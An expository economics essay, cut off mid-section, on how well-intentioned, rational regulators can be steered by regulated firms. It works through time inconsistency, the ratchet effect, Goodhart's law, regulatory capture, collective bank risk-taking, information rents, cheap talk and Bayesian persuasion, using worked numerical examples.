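# How rational, well-intentioned regulators can be manipulated by those they regulate

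## What it means to manipulate a rational, well-intentioned regulator

A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces rules for an industry or market. It can want only the public good, reason correctly from what it knows, and still choose a rule that benefits one of the parties it regulates at the expense of everyone else. This happens when that party predicts how the regulator will respond and acts so that the response the party wants becomes the regulator's best remaining option.

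Teachers face a small version of this problem. Suppose a teacher sets an essay due on Friday, wanting only that her students learn from writing it. By Friday, half the class has barely begun, and she can either collect unfinished essays or move the deadline to Monday. Monday is the better choice, and those students put off the work because they expected her to see that. She ends up with a deadline she would never have picked at the start of the week, even though she made no mistake on Friday and nobody lied to her or pressured her.

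### The regulator's choice

A benevolent regulator has one aim, a stated public objective such as total welfare or fairness. If it is also rational, it predicts how everyone would behave under each available rule, rather than assuming they would carry on as before, and picks the rule with the best expected result.

Let S be the set of things the regulated parties can do, m a rule, and V(S, m) the score on the public objective that the regulator expects once everyone has adapted to m. The regulator picks the m with the highest V(S, m). *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) models such a regulator in markets where AI language models bargain on people's behalf. The regulator chooses among eight or twelve candidate sets of rules, depending on the type of market, to maximise either fairness or efficiency. Where one set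 of rules could lead to several stable patterns of behaviour, it averages the score over them rather than assuming the most favourable one.

"Best" also depends on what the regulator can see. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on that year's economics prize, describes the model of regulation that Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1986. In the model, the regulator maximises total social surplus, which is what consumers gain plus what the firm's manager gains, minus the full cost to taxpayers of the money that goes to the firm. The regulator can observe the firm's final production cost, but not how hard the manager worked to keep it down or how efficient the firm's technology was to begin with, so a high cost may reflect inefficient technology or low effort.

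Private information is what the firm knows and the regulator does not. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) illustrates the trouble it causes with the sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade halfway between the two. Erika gains by naming a little more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have gained her very little and gets a better price on the rest. Peter names a little less than it is worth to him for the same reason. If their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with simple linear bidding they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. Some sales that would have benefited both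 of them therefore never happen, even though both bargain sensibly.

The halfway rule is a mechanism, a set of rules that turns what participants say or do into an outcome. The shaded prices form an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The teacher and her class are also in equilibrium. As long as she will extend the deadline, no student gains by starting early, and once they have all started late, she gains nothing by keeping the Friday deadline.

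She lacks commitment, the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it when changing it would later look better. If the class knew that she never extended a deadline, she would collect finished essays on Friday and have nobody to punish. But she also could not extend it for a class with a good excuse. The Academy credits Tirole with showing that the justifications for public intervention are frequently problems of private information and credible commitment, and much of the theory of manipulation derives from the same two problems.

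### Three routes

An agent manipulates a regulator when it shapes an action or a piece of information so that the regulator's own best response serves the agent. Agents have three main ways of doing this.

The students acted before the regulator set its rule. Regulated firms do the same under what economists call the ratchet effect. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* on Tirole's award explains it with a regulator and a producer who can sign only a series of short contracts. A low-cost producer that works hard earns large profits in the first period. The regulator sees the profits and may tighten the next contract, and it is right to do so given what it has just learned. A producer that expects this works less hard from the start so that the regulator learns less.

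A second route is to control what the regulator knows. Take a price cap, which limits what a firm may charge and lets it keep whatever it saves below the cap. As the blog Conversable Economist points out in *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014), the firm has reason to make its costs look high while the regulator is setting the cap, then cut them sharply and earn high profits for a few years, then claim high costs again when the cap comes up for renewal. A sensible regulator will suspect this but won't know how much the firm is exaggerating, and a cap set too low could drive an honest high-cost firm out of business. The routes can also overlap, because a firm that exaggerates its costs before a renewal is both hiding facts and acting before the next rule is set.

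Finally, agents can game what a rule measures by improving the measured quantity without serving the rule's purpose. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard statement of this danger. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original form, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Suppose a teacher notices that longer essays are usually better and starts to give marks for length. Students will soon pad their essays. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the original regularity need not have been a fluke. Longer essays may really have been better when students gained nothing by writing more, but the teacher changed that by rewarding length. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a broader modern usage, in which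 people optimize a useful metric until improving it further does no good or does harm.

Gaming counts as manipulation of a rational regulator only if the regulator foresaw the padding and chose to reward length anyway because every other rule available to it was worse. A regulator that never considered padding made a mistake.

### Capture, fraud and design error

The best-known account of regulation that serves industry starts from a different premise, that politicians have aims besides the public good. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In return, they provide the two things a political party needs, votes and resources, the latter including campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. A representative who turns down ten large industries will find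 them working to elect "a more complaisant successor". Stigler grants that a politician sure of re-election would vote against harmful policies every time. But politicians also want to keep their seats, and industries use that to influence them. Stigler's explanation depends on this reward and threat, while the teacher's problem would remain without them.

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, separates the two ideas by adding one difficulty at a time. He begins with what he calls "the myth of the benevolent informed Government", which means well and knows everything but makes errors of judgement. Next he gives the regulated parties private information, then limits the contracts that the government can write and keep, and only in the last step drops benevolence and lets interest groups in. The manipulation argument belongs to the two middle steps, where the government is still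 benevolent. Benevolence may be a myth in real governments, but assuming it makes the case harder to prove and so more informative. If agents can steer even a benevolent regulator, appointing more honest officials will not solve the problem.

The two are much harder to tell apart in an actual regulator's record. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, American states with longer railway hauls tended to allow heavier trucks. Trucks threatened railways least on long hauls, so he read this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese reply in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the states with longer hauls may simply have been more thinly populated. Heavy trucks put fewer people at risk in such states, so a regulator that cared only about safety and commerce could have set the same limits.

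Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, respond to this kind of ambiguity with a stricter definition. On their account, capture occurs when the "intent and action of the industry itself" direct regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Anyone who alleges it ought to do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
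- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A benefit to industry is far from enough to show that a regulator was manipulated, since coincidence, mistakes, bureaucratic drift or a good public-interest rule could all produce one. A suggestive document is not enough either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because the railways could make the commission useful to themselves. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome and gives no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

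Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers bribes and threats, but also a shared outlook that the regulator may not notice it has absorbed, so the official need not be corrupt or frightened. A firm that repeatedly and deliberately steered a benevolent regulator away from the public interest would therefore have captured it in this sense. Manipulation thus overlaps with capture, and is clearly distinct only from capture by reward or pressure. A single well-timed move can manipulate a regulator, but it is not capture because it is not "consistent or repeated". A campaign of threats can capture a regulator, but it lacks the subtlety of manipulation.

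Fraud is easier to distinguish from manipulation, at least in principle. A regulator that relies on forged test results has reasoned correctly from false inputs, and the remedy is to find and punish the forgery. But a firm can manipulate a regulator without lying. For example, the producer that works slowly under the ratchet effect may file accurate accounts. Some firms combine fraud and manipulation, and when a firm's success depended on false statements, the case is weak evidence that honest strategic behaviour would have been enough.

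The remaining case, design error, is probably the one most often mistaken for manipulation. The Academy's example is rate-of-return regulation, which lets a firm charge above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) as long as its return stays under a ceiling. When costs rise, the regulator lets prices rise to match, so the firm has no real reason to cut them. The firm also has reason to invest too much in capital relative to other inputs, as Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962. Regulators used this scheme as a rule of thumb and had not based it on a prediction of how firms would respond.

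More sophisticated rules can fail in the same way. In 1979 Ingo Vogelsang and Jörg Finsinger proposed a scheme for a regulator that knew neither the firm's costs nor its demand. It tied the average price the firm could charge to its previous prices and observed costs, and over time it would bring prices to the least inefficient level that still let the firm break even. The result holds if the firm thinks only about the current period, which the Academy calls a very strong assumption. If a regulator used the scheme on a firm that also considered future periods, it would have failed to think ahead. In every such case, the regulator erred if it would have chosen another available rule had it predicted the firm's reaction; otherwise, the loss comes from its situation.

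### Harm compared with what?

Whether manipulation has hurt anyone depends on what we compare the outcome with. Three situations matter: the one before the agent acts, the one after the agent acts if the regulator does not respond, and the one after the regulator responds. In the teacher's case, the first is finished essays on Friday, the second is fragments on Friday, and the third is finished essays on Monday.

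Shapira and colleagues give a numerical example in which two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator picks the bargaining rules to maximise fairness. Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it and fairness would fall, so the regulator changes the rules, and then nobody uses the model. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

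| Comparison | What it measures | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| After the response, against the world before | Overall loss since the move | 1.000 to 0.990 |
| After the response, against no response | Benefit of responding | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| No response, against the world before | Damage the move would do unanswered | 1.000 to 0.976 |

The regulator is worse off than it was before the release, but better off than if it had kept its old rule. The agent's move changed the situation from S to S′, and the regulator responded by replacing its old rule, m₀, with a new one, m₁. If V(S, m) is the regulator's score for rule m in situation S, then V(S′, m₁) cannot be lower than V(S′, m₀), because the regulator chose the highest-scoring rule in S′ and m₀ was still available. A regulator that predicts correctly and is free to keep its old rule therefore never loses by responding. But V(S′, m₁)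 can be lower than V(S, m₀), because the agent's move changed what every rule would lead to, and the best rule in S′ may be worse for the regulator than the best rule in S was.

The right comparison depends on the question. Judging whether the regulator should have changed the rules once the model was out requires a comparison with no response. The world before the move is the right baseline for asking whether the regulator should have tried to prevent the release or bind itself in advance. That baseline can exaggerate the harm if the new technology was coming anyway, because the old world would not have lasted. When the agent's move is to withhold a fact, the closest equivalent to the world before the move is the rule the regulator would have chosen had it known that fact.

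The choice of objective also matters. In the same example, Alice's payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.52 and Bob's falls from 0.50 to 0.46, while the fairness score falls by only 0.01. The score changes little near equality. For a share p of the surplus it is 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², so a split of 55 to 45 still scores 0.99. Bob might reasonably feel that the score understates his loss. Carpenter and Moss add another baseline, no regulation at all. They call capture weak when it reduces the net benefit of regulation but leaves it positive, so a rule that an agent has bent in its own favour may still be well worth having. They call capture strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it wholesale.

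Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the argument. A formal model can prove that manipulation is possible under stated assumptions, but it can't show how often those assumptions hold. Researchers can simulate the same market with and without the agent's move, which gives all three comparisons, though Shapira and colleagues caution that a purpose-built simulation may depend on its designer's assumptions. Laboratory experiments test whether real people behave strategically when they benefit from it, usually under only a few rules. Field data record what firms did under the rule in force, but seldom what they would have done under another. Documented cases provide the best evidence of what a firm intended but don't reliably show how common such conduct is.

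## Models of firms that act before the rule is set

Economists call the teacher's problem time inconsistency. At the start of the week, it is best for her to announce a fixed Friday deadline, but by Friday she would do better not to enforce it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government can face the same problem even if everyone agrees on its objective and it knows exactly what its policies will do. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) notes that the problem arises even among households with identical tastes.

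Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 6 to the owners, that floods would do 20 of damage to unprotected houses, and that levees cost the public 10. The total is 0 with no houses, −14 with houses and no levees, and −4 with houses and levees. The government builds the levees because −4 is better than −14, and the public pays 10 so that the owners can gain 6. If the owners were sure that the government would never build levees, they would expect to lose 14 by building and would live somewhere else.

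The general argument takes one line of calculus. Let a be what people do early on, m the rule that the regulator sets later, and V(a, m) the score on the public objective. People choose a according to the rule they expect, so a rule announced in advance affects the score in two ways:

dV/dm = ∂V/∂m + (∂V/∂a)(da/dm)

The term ∂V/∂m is the direct effect of the rule, and the rest is its effect through early behaviour. By the time the regulator sets the rule, a has already happened, so only the direct effect still matters. The regulator will therefore pick a different rule from the one it would have liked to announce, unless early behaviour did not depend on the expected rule or a small change in that behaviour would not have changed the score. This result doesn't require people to forecast the rule perfectly, only to have some idea of how the regulator responds to circumstances.

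The best-known application is to inflation. Suppose that unemployment u falls below its natural rate u* only when inflation x exceeds what people expected, so that u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where xᵉ is expected inflation and λ is a positive constant. If people expect no inflation, a little inflation raises employment, so a government that cares about jobs will be tempted to create some. But people anticipate this and expect more inflation, up to the point where the government no longer wants to exceed their expectations. The economy ends up with high inflation, and unemployment stays at its natural rate.

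Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that varies an investment tax credit to steady the economy. It estimates how firms invest, sets the credit that looks best, finds that firms now invest differently, and estimates again. In one run the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit unchanged, and in another the economy swung more widely with every round. This government makes a design error, since it keeps assuming that firms will not react. The flood plain is the better model of a rational regulator because the government that builds the levees makes no error.

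### Holding back output

Under the ratchet effect, the firm chooses to perform badly early on. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a central planner who buys output from a firm without knowing how productive it is and who cannot commit to future terms. Their longer 1983 report, under the same title, works through the model in detail.

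The planner first offers the firm a bonus for each unit and a fixed payment or charge, and the firm chooses how much to produce. The planner sees the output, revises its opinion of the firm and offers new terms, and the firm chooses again. Throughout, the planner maximises the value of the output, minus the cost of producing it, minus a social cost for every dollar raised to pay the firm. The firm's profit counts in this total, so the planner cuts payments only because raising public money is costly.

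Suppose producing y units costs a less able firm y²/2 and an able firm y²/4. The planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit and changes only the fixed charge from year to year. The less able firm makes 1 unit and earns a profit of 0.5 before the charge, while the able firm can make 2 units and earn 1. A planner that cannot tell the firms apart and wants both to operate sets the charge at 0.5.

If the able firm makes 2 units in the first year, it keeps 0.5. But the planner then knows the firm is able and raises the charge to 1, so the firm keeps nothing in the second year. If the firm makes only 1 unit in the first year, it keeps 0.25 and the planner learns nothing. The charge stays at 0.5, so the firm can make 2 units in the second year and keep 0.5. Holding back therefore earns the firm 0.75 over the two years, compared with 0.5 for working at full capacity. Society loses a unit of output that the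 firm could have produced for less than it was worth.

A planner that anticipates this can respond in two ways. It can pay a higher bonus in the first period, which makes holding back more costly. In the example, the bonus would have to rise to about 1.41 before the able firm was sure to reveal itself, over 40% more than the planner would pay if it knew the firm's ability. Freixas and colleagues show that when a higher bonus always makes hiding more costly, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single period. The planner can instead offer terms so harsh that a less able firm will not produce, which leaves the able firm nobody to imitate. This is sometimes the best policy even when the planner would want both kinds of firm to produce in a single period. An honest but less able firm can therefore lose its business because an able firm might have imitated it.

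In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985), Laffont and Tirole study a related model in which the firm's effort also affects its results. They find that no first-period terms can fully separate able firms from less able ones, so some firms can always hide how able they are.

The planner would do at least as well in every case if it could commit, because it could promise to do what it would have done anyway. In the model, an able firm can gain by holding back even when the planner wants only the public good and understands the game. Laboratory experiments can test whether people really do this.

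### Committing to quality first

The able firm in the ratchet model profits from the planner's ignorance, but a firm can also weaken a rule by acting openly. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, consider a market with two firms, one of which sells a better product (for example, a cleaner or safer one). The high-quality firm commits to a quality level, then the regulator sets a minimum standard that maximises total welfare, and the firms compete under it.

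In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, which uses an earlier version of the model, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) find that a minimum standard leads both firms to raise quality, cut prices and sell more. Welfare rises, but the industry's profits fall because the two products are more alike and the firms compete harder on price. The high-quality firm therefore prefers a weaker standard, and it gets one by committing first. Welfare is then lower than if the regulator had moved first.

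The likely reason is that once the better firm has fixed its quality, a stricter standard can raise only the quality of the worse product, so the regulator has less to gain from being strict. The comparison is with a standard set before either firm had committed, so the result doesn't mean that the public would be better off with no standard.

Lutz and colleagues draw two practical lessons. The first is that the public often praises firms for going beyond legal requirements, especially on the environment, when the firms may be doing so to soften future requirements. The second is that long delays between a law that orders new standards and the standards themselves are dangerous because they give firms time to commit. A regulator in this position needs both to be able to stick to a rule and to announce it before the firm commits.

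### Taking risks together

In the third model, the early action is a gamble that is profitable only if many other banks gamble too. In Farhi and Tirole's (2012) *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, banks first choose how much to invest and how much short-term debt to take on. More short-term debt lets a bank grow larger but leaves it short of cash in a crisis. If a crisis then hits all the banks at once, the central bank decides how far to cut interest rates so that they can borrow what they need to continue. It maximizes a weighted average of consumers' welfare and the scale on which banks keep operating, because borrowers and employees, as well as bankers, depend on the banks.

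Cutting interest rates is a blunt way to help banks. It makes savers subsidize banks, and the subsidy grows with the amount the banks borrow. It also gives cheap credit to everyone else, including firms with bad projects, and leaves the central bank with less credibility in the next crisis. Farhi and Tirole treat these last two harms as roughly fixed, so the central bank won't accept them to save a few banks but will to save most of them.

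In an invented example, there are ten banks and a crisis is certain. Every bank that has taken risks will fail unless the regulator rescues it, and each failure costs society 3. A general rescue costs 20 however many banks need it. A safe bank earns 5, while a risky bank earns 8 if rescued and 2 if not. The regulator wants to minimize the cost to the public.

| Risky banks | Cost without a rescue | Cost with a rescue | Regulator's best choice | Each risky bank earns |
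|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | No rescue | 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 20 | No rescue | 2 |
| 7 | 21 | 20 | Rescue | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | Rescue | 8 |

Suppose all ten banks are safe. The regulator would let a single risky bank fail, so a bank that switched to risk would earn 2 instead of 5. No bank wants to switch, so "all safe" is an equilibrium. Now suppose all ten are risky. If one switched to safety, the failure of the other nine would cost 27, so the regulator would still pay for the rescue, and the bank that switched would earn 5 instead of 8. "All risky" is therefore an equilibrium too. The regulator makes the best available choice in both equilibria, but the public pays nothing in the first and 20 in the second.

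No mixture of safe and risky banks is stable. With six or fewer risky banks, each risky bank would rather be safe, and with seven or more, each safe bank would rather be risky. A bank therefore takes risks if it expects at least six others to do so. Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." They also find that banks able to choose their kind of risk will choose risks that make them fail at the same time as the others. Ordinary financial theory predicts the opposite, since a firm should prefer to take its risks when the rest of the economy is doing well.

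Making banks smaller would not help in this example either. If each bank were split in half, the regulator would still have to choose between twenty failures costing 1.5 each, or 30 in total, and a rescue costing 20. Farhi and Tirole likewise find no benefit from breaking up banks in their model, because the problem is how much risk the banks take as a group.

Whether this counts as harm depends on how much weight the regulator gives the banks' profits. The ten banks earn 80 between them in the risky equilibrium and 50 in the safe one. If the regulator valued their profits as highly as the public's money, the extra 30 would outweigh the rescue cost of 20. Farhi and Tirole rule this out by assuming that the banks and those who depend on them get a low enough weight that handing them consumers' money would reduce welfare. Under that assumption, a central bank that could commit would promise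 not to cut rates in a crisis, and the banks would keep enough cash to get through one.

The banks are also a slightly odd case of manipulation, because in the risky equilibrium no single bank forces the rescue. The rescue would happen without any particular bank, and nobody has to organise the gamble. Each bank merely predicts the regulator's response correctly and profits from it, but together the banks steer the regulator, much as the class did with the teacher.

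Farhi and Tirole argue that something like this lay behind the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In January 2007 the Dutch bank ABN Amro administered off-balance-sheet vehicles whose short-term borrowing was about twice the bank's own equity. Such borrowing does not prove that banks were counting on a rescue, because some may have misjudged the risk and others were exploiting gaps in the rules on bank capital. Farhi and Tirole accept both explanations and point out that the incentive to take risks would then spread to other banks. In the example, if six banks take risks by mistake, the other four do best to take them deliberately.

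### Innovating to raise rivals' costs

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives the main reply to the claim that regulators need commitment. In the first of his model's four periods, the regulator announces an environmental standard. Firms then invest in technology that makes the standard cheaper to meet, the regulator revises the standard after seeing the results, and the firms compete to sell their product. The regulator maximises profits plus consumers' gains minus the harm from pollution. Nobody has private information, so any loss comes only from the regulator's freedom to revise the standard.

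A firm with no competitors has an incentive not to develop cleaner technology. The technology would make a strict standard cheaper to meet, so the regulator would respond with a stricter one, which would take away much of the firm's gain. With two firms, each also has an incentive to develop the technology, because a stricter standard raises its rival's costs and lets the firm with better technology take some of the rival's sales. A firm that held back would risk losing sales to its rival.

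Puller solved the model numerically for one set of assumptions about demand and costs. In the table, the standard is the share of pollution that firms must eliminate from each unit of output. The last column compares the improvement over no regulation with the improvement that an ideal planner could achieve by choosing both the standard and the technology.

| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Standard | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
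|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

When the regulator cannot commit to a rule in advance, the single firm does not innovate, and the regulator achieves 15 percentage points less of the possible gain. This regulation is still much better than none. With two competing firms, the regulator gains almost nothing from being able to commit.

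The offsetting effect occurs only if a firm can keep its technology to itself. If 80% or more of each firm's progress spills over to the other, neither innovates. Even then, roughly nine-tenths of the possible gain remains, because the regulator can impose a fairly strict standard without any new technology.

In Puller's model, when one firm can comply more cheaply than the other, a middle range of cost differences leads the firm with lower costs to innovate more if the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance than if it can. The firm hopes that the regulator will respond with a standard its rival cannot afford, and in part of that range the regulator does so and drives the rival out of the market. The firm has manipulated the regulator into removing its competitor, but the standard is still the best choice by the regulator's own objective, since consumers gain and pollution falls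 enough to make up for the lost competition. With still larger cost differences, the regulator prefers not to regulate at all, and pollution stays high.

Puller offers two main examples of firms that may have innovated for this reason, the oil company Unocal and the chemical company DuPont. DuPont was a leading maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and foams and damage the ozone layer. It invested more than $400 million in substitutes and supported the limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. It also announced that it would start its own phase-out a year early. Smaller producers were far behind on substitutes. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said that the difficulties in the negotiations were all about "who was going to gain an edge over who".

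Puller also mentions Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy standards. An executive at Maytag, a competitor, complained that Whirlpool believed it could use regulation to its advantage. In both cases, the evidence about motives comes from rivals, officials and outside analysts, and neither case shows what the rule would have been if the firm had not invested. DuPont and Whirlpool stood to gain from strict rules, but the public may have gained too.

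Other cases look more like the ratchet effect. California adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, then relaxed the schedule several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible. Advocates of electric vehicles accused carmakers of suppressing fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation. The delays are consistent with that accusation, but also with the technology being hard to develop. Puller admits that his results are sensitive to his assumptions and that they are hard to match to a particular industry. He proposes testing the theory by comparing firms whose regulators can commit to different degrees.

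The type of rule also affects firms' incentives to innovate. If the regulator taxes emissions instead of setting a standard, better technology leads it to lower the tax. A firm then has an extra reason to innovate because its own tax will fall, but also a reason to hold back because its rivals' taxes will fall too. Puller finds that auctioned pollution permits create the same incentives as a tax when the permit market is competitive. A regulator that knows how firms are likely to respond can therefore choose a rule that encourages innovation without having to commit to one in advance.

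### When commitment protects the regulator

Puller concludes that rules are not necessarily better than discretion, while Freixas and colleagues conclude that a planner always prefers to commit. Both can be right because they mean different things by commitment. Puller's regulator commits to one fixed standard, whatever firms invent, while the planner in the ratchet model can commit to terms that depend on what the firm does. If Puller's regulator could do the same, it could do at least as well as under discretion by announcing in advance the standard it would choose for each level of innovation. Discretion can therefore beat a rigid rule, but not the best flexible one. More clean technology also doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare. In Puller's example with two identical firms, commitment gives very slightly higher welfare than discretion.

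A fully flexible rule is usually impractical, however, because the regulator would have to describe its response to technologies that do not exist yet. Freixas and colleagues note that planners may learn new things about a firm over time, and that a plan covering all of them in advance would be very costly to write. They add that a planner's promises may not be believed, and that its successor may not feel bound to keep them. I expect discretion to do better than a fixed standard when circumstances are likely to change a lot and firms compete hard. The case for binding the regulator is much stronger when one firm dominates and the facts are fairly stable.

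Kydland and Prescott suggest that a legislature could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, which would leave almost no room for discretion. They want rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and hard to change "in all but emergency situations". But a banking crisis is an emergency, so the exception would apply in the very situation the banks are counting on. In the ten-bank example, a regulator that had promised never to rescue a bank could cut its loss from 30 to 20 by breaking its promise, so the banks have no reason to believe it unless somebody else can enforce it.

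When a promise isn't credible, the regulator may be able to restrict the early action instead. A law against building on the flood plain works even if everyone knows the government would protect any houses there. Farhi and Tirole similarly recommend requiring banks to hold a minimum level of liquid assets or, equivalently, capping their short-term debt. In a working paper with the same title, Farhi and Tirole (2009) add that the regulator must also monitor the quality of those assets.

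If such regulation is costly, Farhi and Tirole would apply it only to the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to rescue. The ten-bank example shows why partial coverage can be enough. If the regulator requires just four banks to be safe, at most six can fail, so a rescue is never worthwhile and the other six choose safety without being required to.

But the regulator can only restrict early actions that it can see. It can see houses on a flood plain and inspect a bank's debts. The planner in the ratchet model cannot order an able firm to work at full capacity, because it does not know the firm's full capacity.

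## Models of firms that control what the regulator knows

A regulator that doesn't know what a firm is capable of can ask, but the firm will base its answer on how the regulator is likely to use it. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator in this position. Their regulator maximises a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit. It announces the price and subsidy that will follow each possible cost report, then asks the monopolist to report its costs.

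### Paying for an honest answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator buys q units for the public. They are worth 10q − q²/2 to the public, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs the firm either 2 or 4 to make, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator gives no weight to the firm's profit.

Guo and Shmaya point out that a fully informed regulator could simply ask for the efficient quantity and cover the firm's costs. In this example, it would buy 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost one, and the public would gain 25 on average.

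Now suppose the regulator has to ask the firm what its costs are. If it offers to cover whatever cost the firm reports, a low-cost firm will claim its units cost 4 each and receive 24 for 6 units that cost it 12 in total. To get the truth, the regulator must let a low-cost firm make a profit of at least 12 for admitting its costs are low. Economists call this extra profit an information rent.

The regulator can reduce the low-cost firm's rent by buying less from any firm that reports high costs, because the low-cost firm then earns less by lying. Each one-unit reduction in that purchase cuts the rent by 2.

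| Regulator's policy | Units if cost is 2 | Units if cost is 4 | Low-cost firm's profit | Public's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost | 8 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Must ask, buys efficient quantities | 8 | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| Must ask, buys less at high cost | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Must ask, buys nothing at high cost | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The third policy is the best available. If ν is the probability that the firm's cost is low, the regulator should stop buying from a high-cost firm once the next unit is worth less than 4 + 2ν/(1 − ν), even though each unit costs only 4 to make. If ν is at least 0.75, the regulator should buy nothing from a high-cost firm, so an honest high-cost firm loses its business, as in the ratchet model.

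Under the best policy, every firm reports its cost truthfully, and the low-cost firm earns 8 because it could have lied. This is a weak form of manipulation, since the firm only has to know something that the regulator doesn't.

The size of the harm depends on how much the regulator values the firm's profit. On average, the public gets 5 less than it would if the regulator had full information, but 4 of this goes to the firm. The remaining 1 is wasted because some units worth more than they would cost are never made. If the regulator valued the firm's profit as highly as the public's money, it would buy the efficient quantities and lose nothing by its ignorance.

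Many regulators cannot pay subsidies because of tight budgets or trade rules. If the regulator in the example could only cap the price consumers pay, its best cap would be 4. The firm would sell 6 units whatever its costs, and consumers would gain 18.

### Why honest messages are vague

Baron and Myerson's regulator can reward a firm for some answers and not others. But when a firm replies to a public consultation, it can often say one thing as easily as another, the regulator can't check the reply, and no payment depends on it. Economists call this cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

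Suppose the ideal limit on a pollutant lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows the ideal limit. The regulator wants to set that limit, and the firm wants one 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual limit and the one it wants.

If the regulator believed precise reports, a firm that knew the ideal limit was 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1, the firm would then add 0.2 instead, and so on, so no precise report can be credible.

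A regulator can believe a firm's report if the report is vague enough. Suppose the firm says only "strict" or "loose", and the regulator takes "strict" to mean that the ideal limit is below 0.3. The regulator sets the limit at 0.15 after hearing "strict" and at 0.65 after hearing "loose". If the ideal limit is exactly 0.3, the firm wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the ideal is lower, the firm prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, the firm prefers 0.65, so the firm has no reason to lie.

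The firm's messages have to become vaguer as its interests diverge from the regulator's. If the firm wants a limit only 0.01 higher than the regulator does, it can credibly send up to seven different messages. With a gap of 0.05 the maximum falls to three, and with 0.1 to two. With a gap of 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the firm.

Cheap talk doesn't harm the regulator compared with silence. In the example, even the two-word message cuts the regulator's expected loss by 63%. The regulator does worse than it would with full information, but the firm doesn't gain from being vague. The limit averages 0.5 whether the firm is vague or perfectly informative, and the firm would also do better if the regulator could trust its precise reports. Cheap talk is therefore a poor example of successful manipulation, because the regulator's justified distrust hurts both sides.

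### Designing the test

A firm does much better if it can produce evidence that the regulator believes. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this case in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, a sender chooses how to investigate a question but cannot hide or alter the result. Their example is a prosecutor who wants to convince a judge, but the argument applies equally to a firm seeking approval for a product.

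Suppose 30 of every 100 products are safe. The regulator approves a product if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, so without a test it rejects all of them. A firm wants its product approved whether or not it is safe. The firm designs a test that passes every safe product and 3/7 of unsafe ones, and the regulator knows exactly how the test works.

Out of 100 products, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the unsafe ones pass. A product that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, just enough for approval, and the firm gets 60% of its products approved. No test could get more products approved, because each unsafe product approved must be matched by a safe one to keep the probability of safety at 50%, and there are only 30 safe ones.

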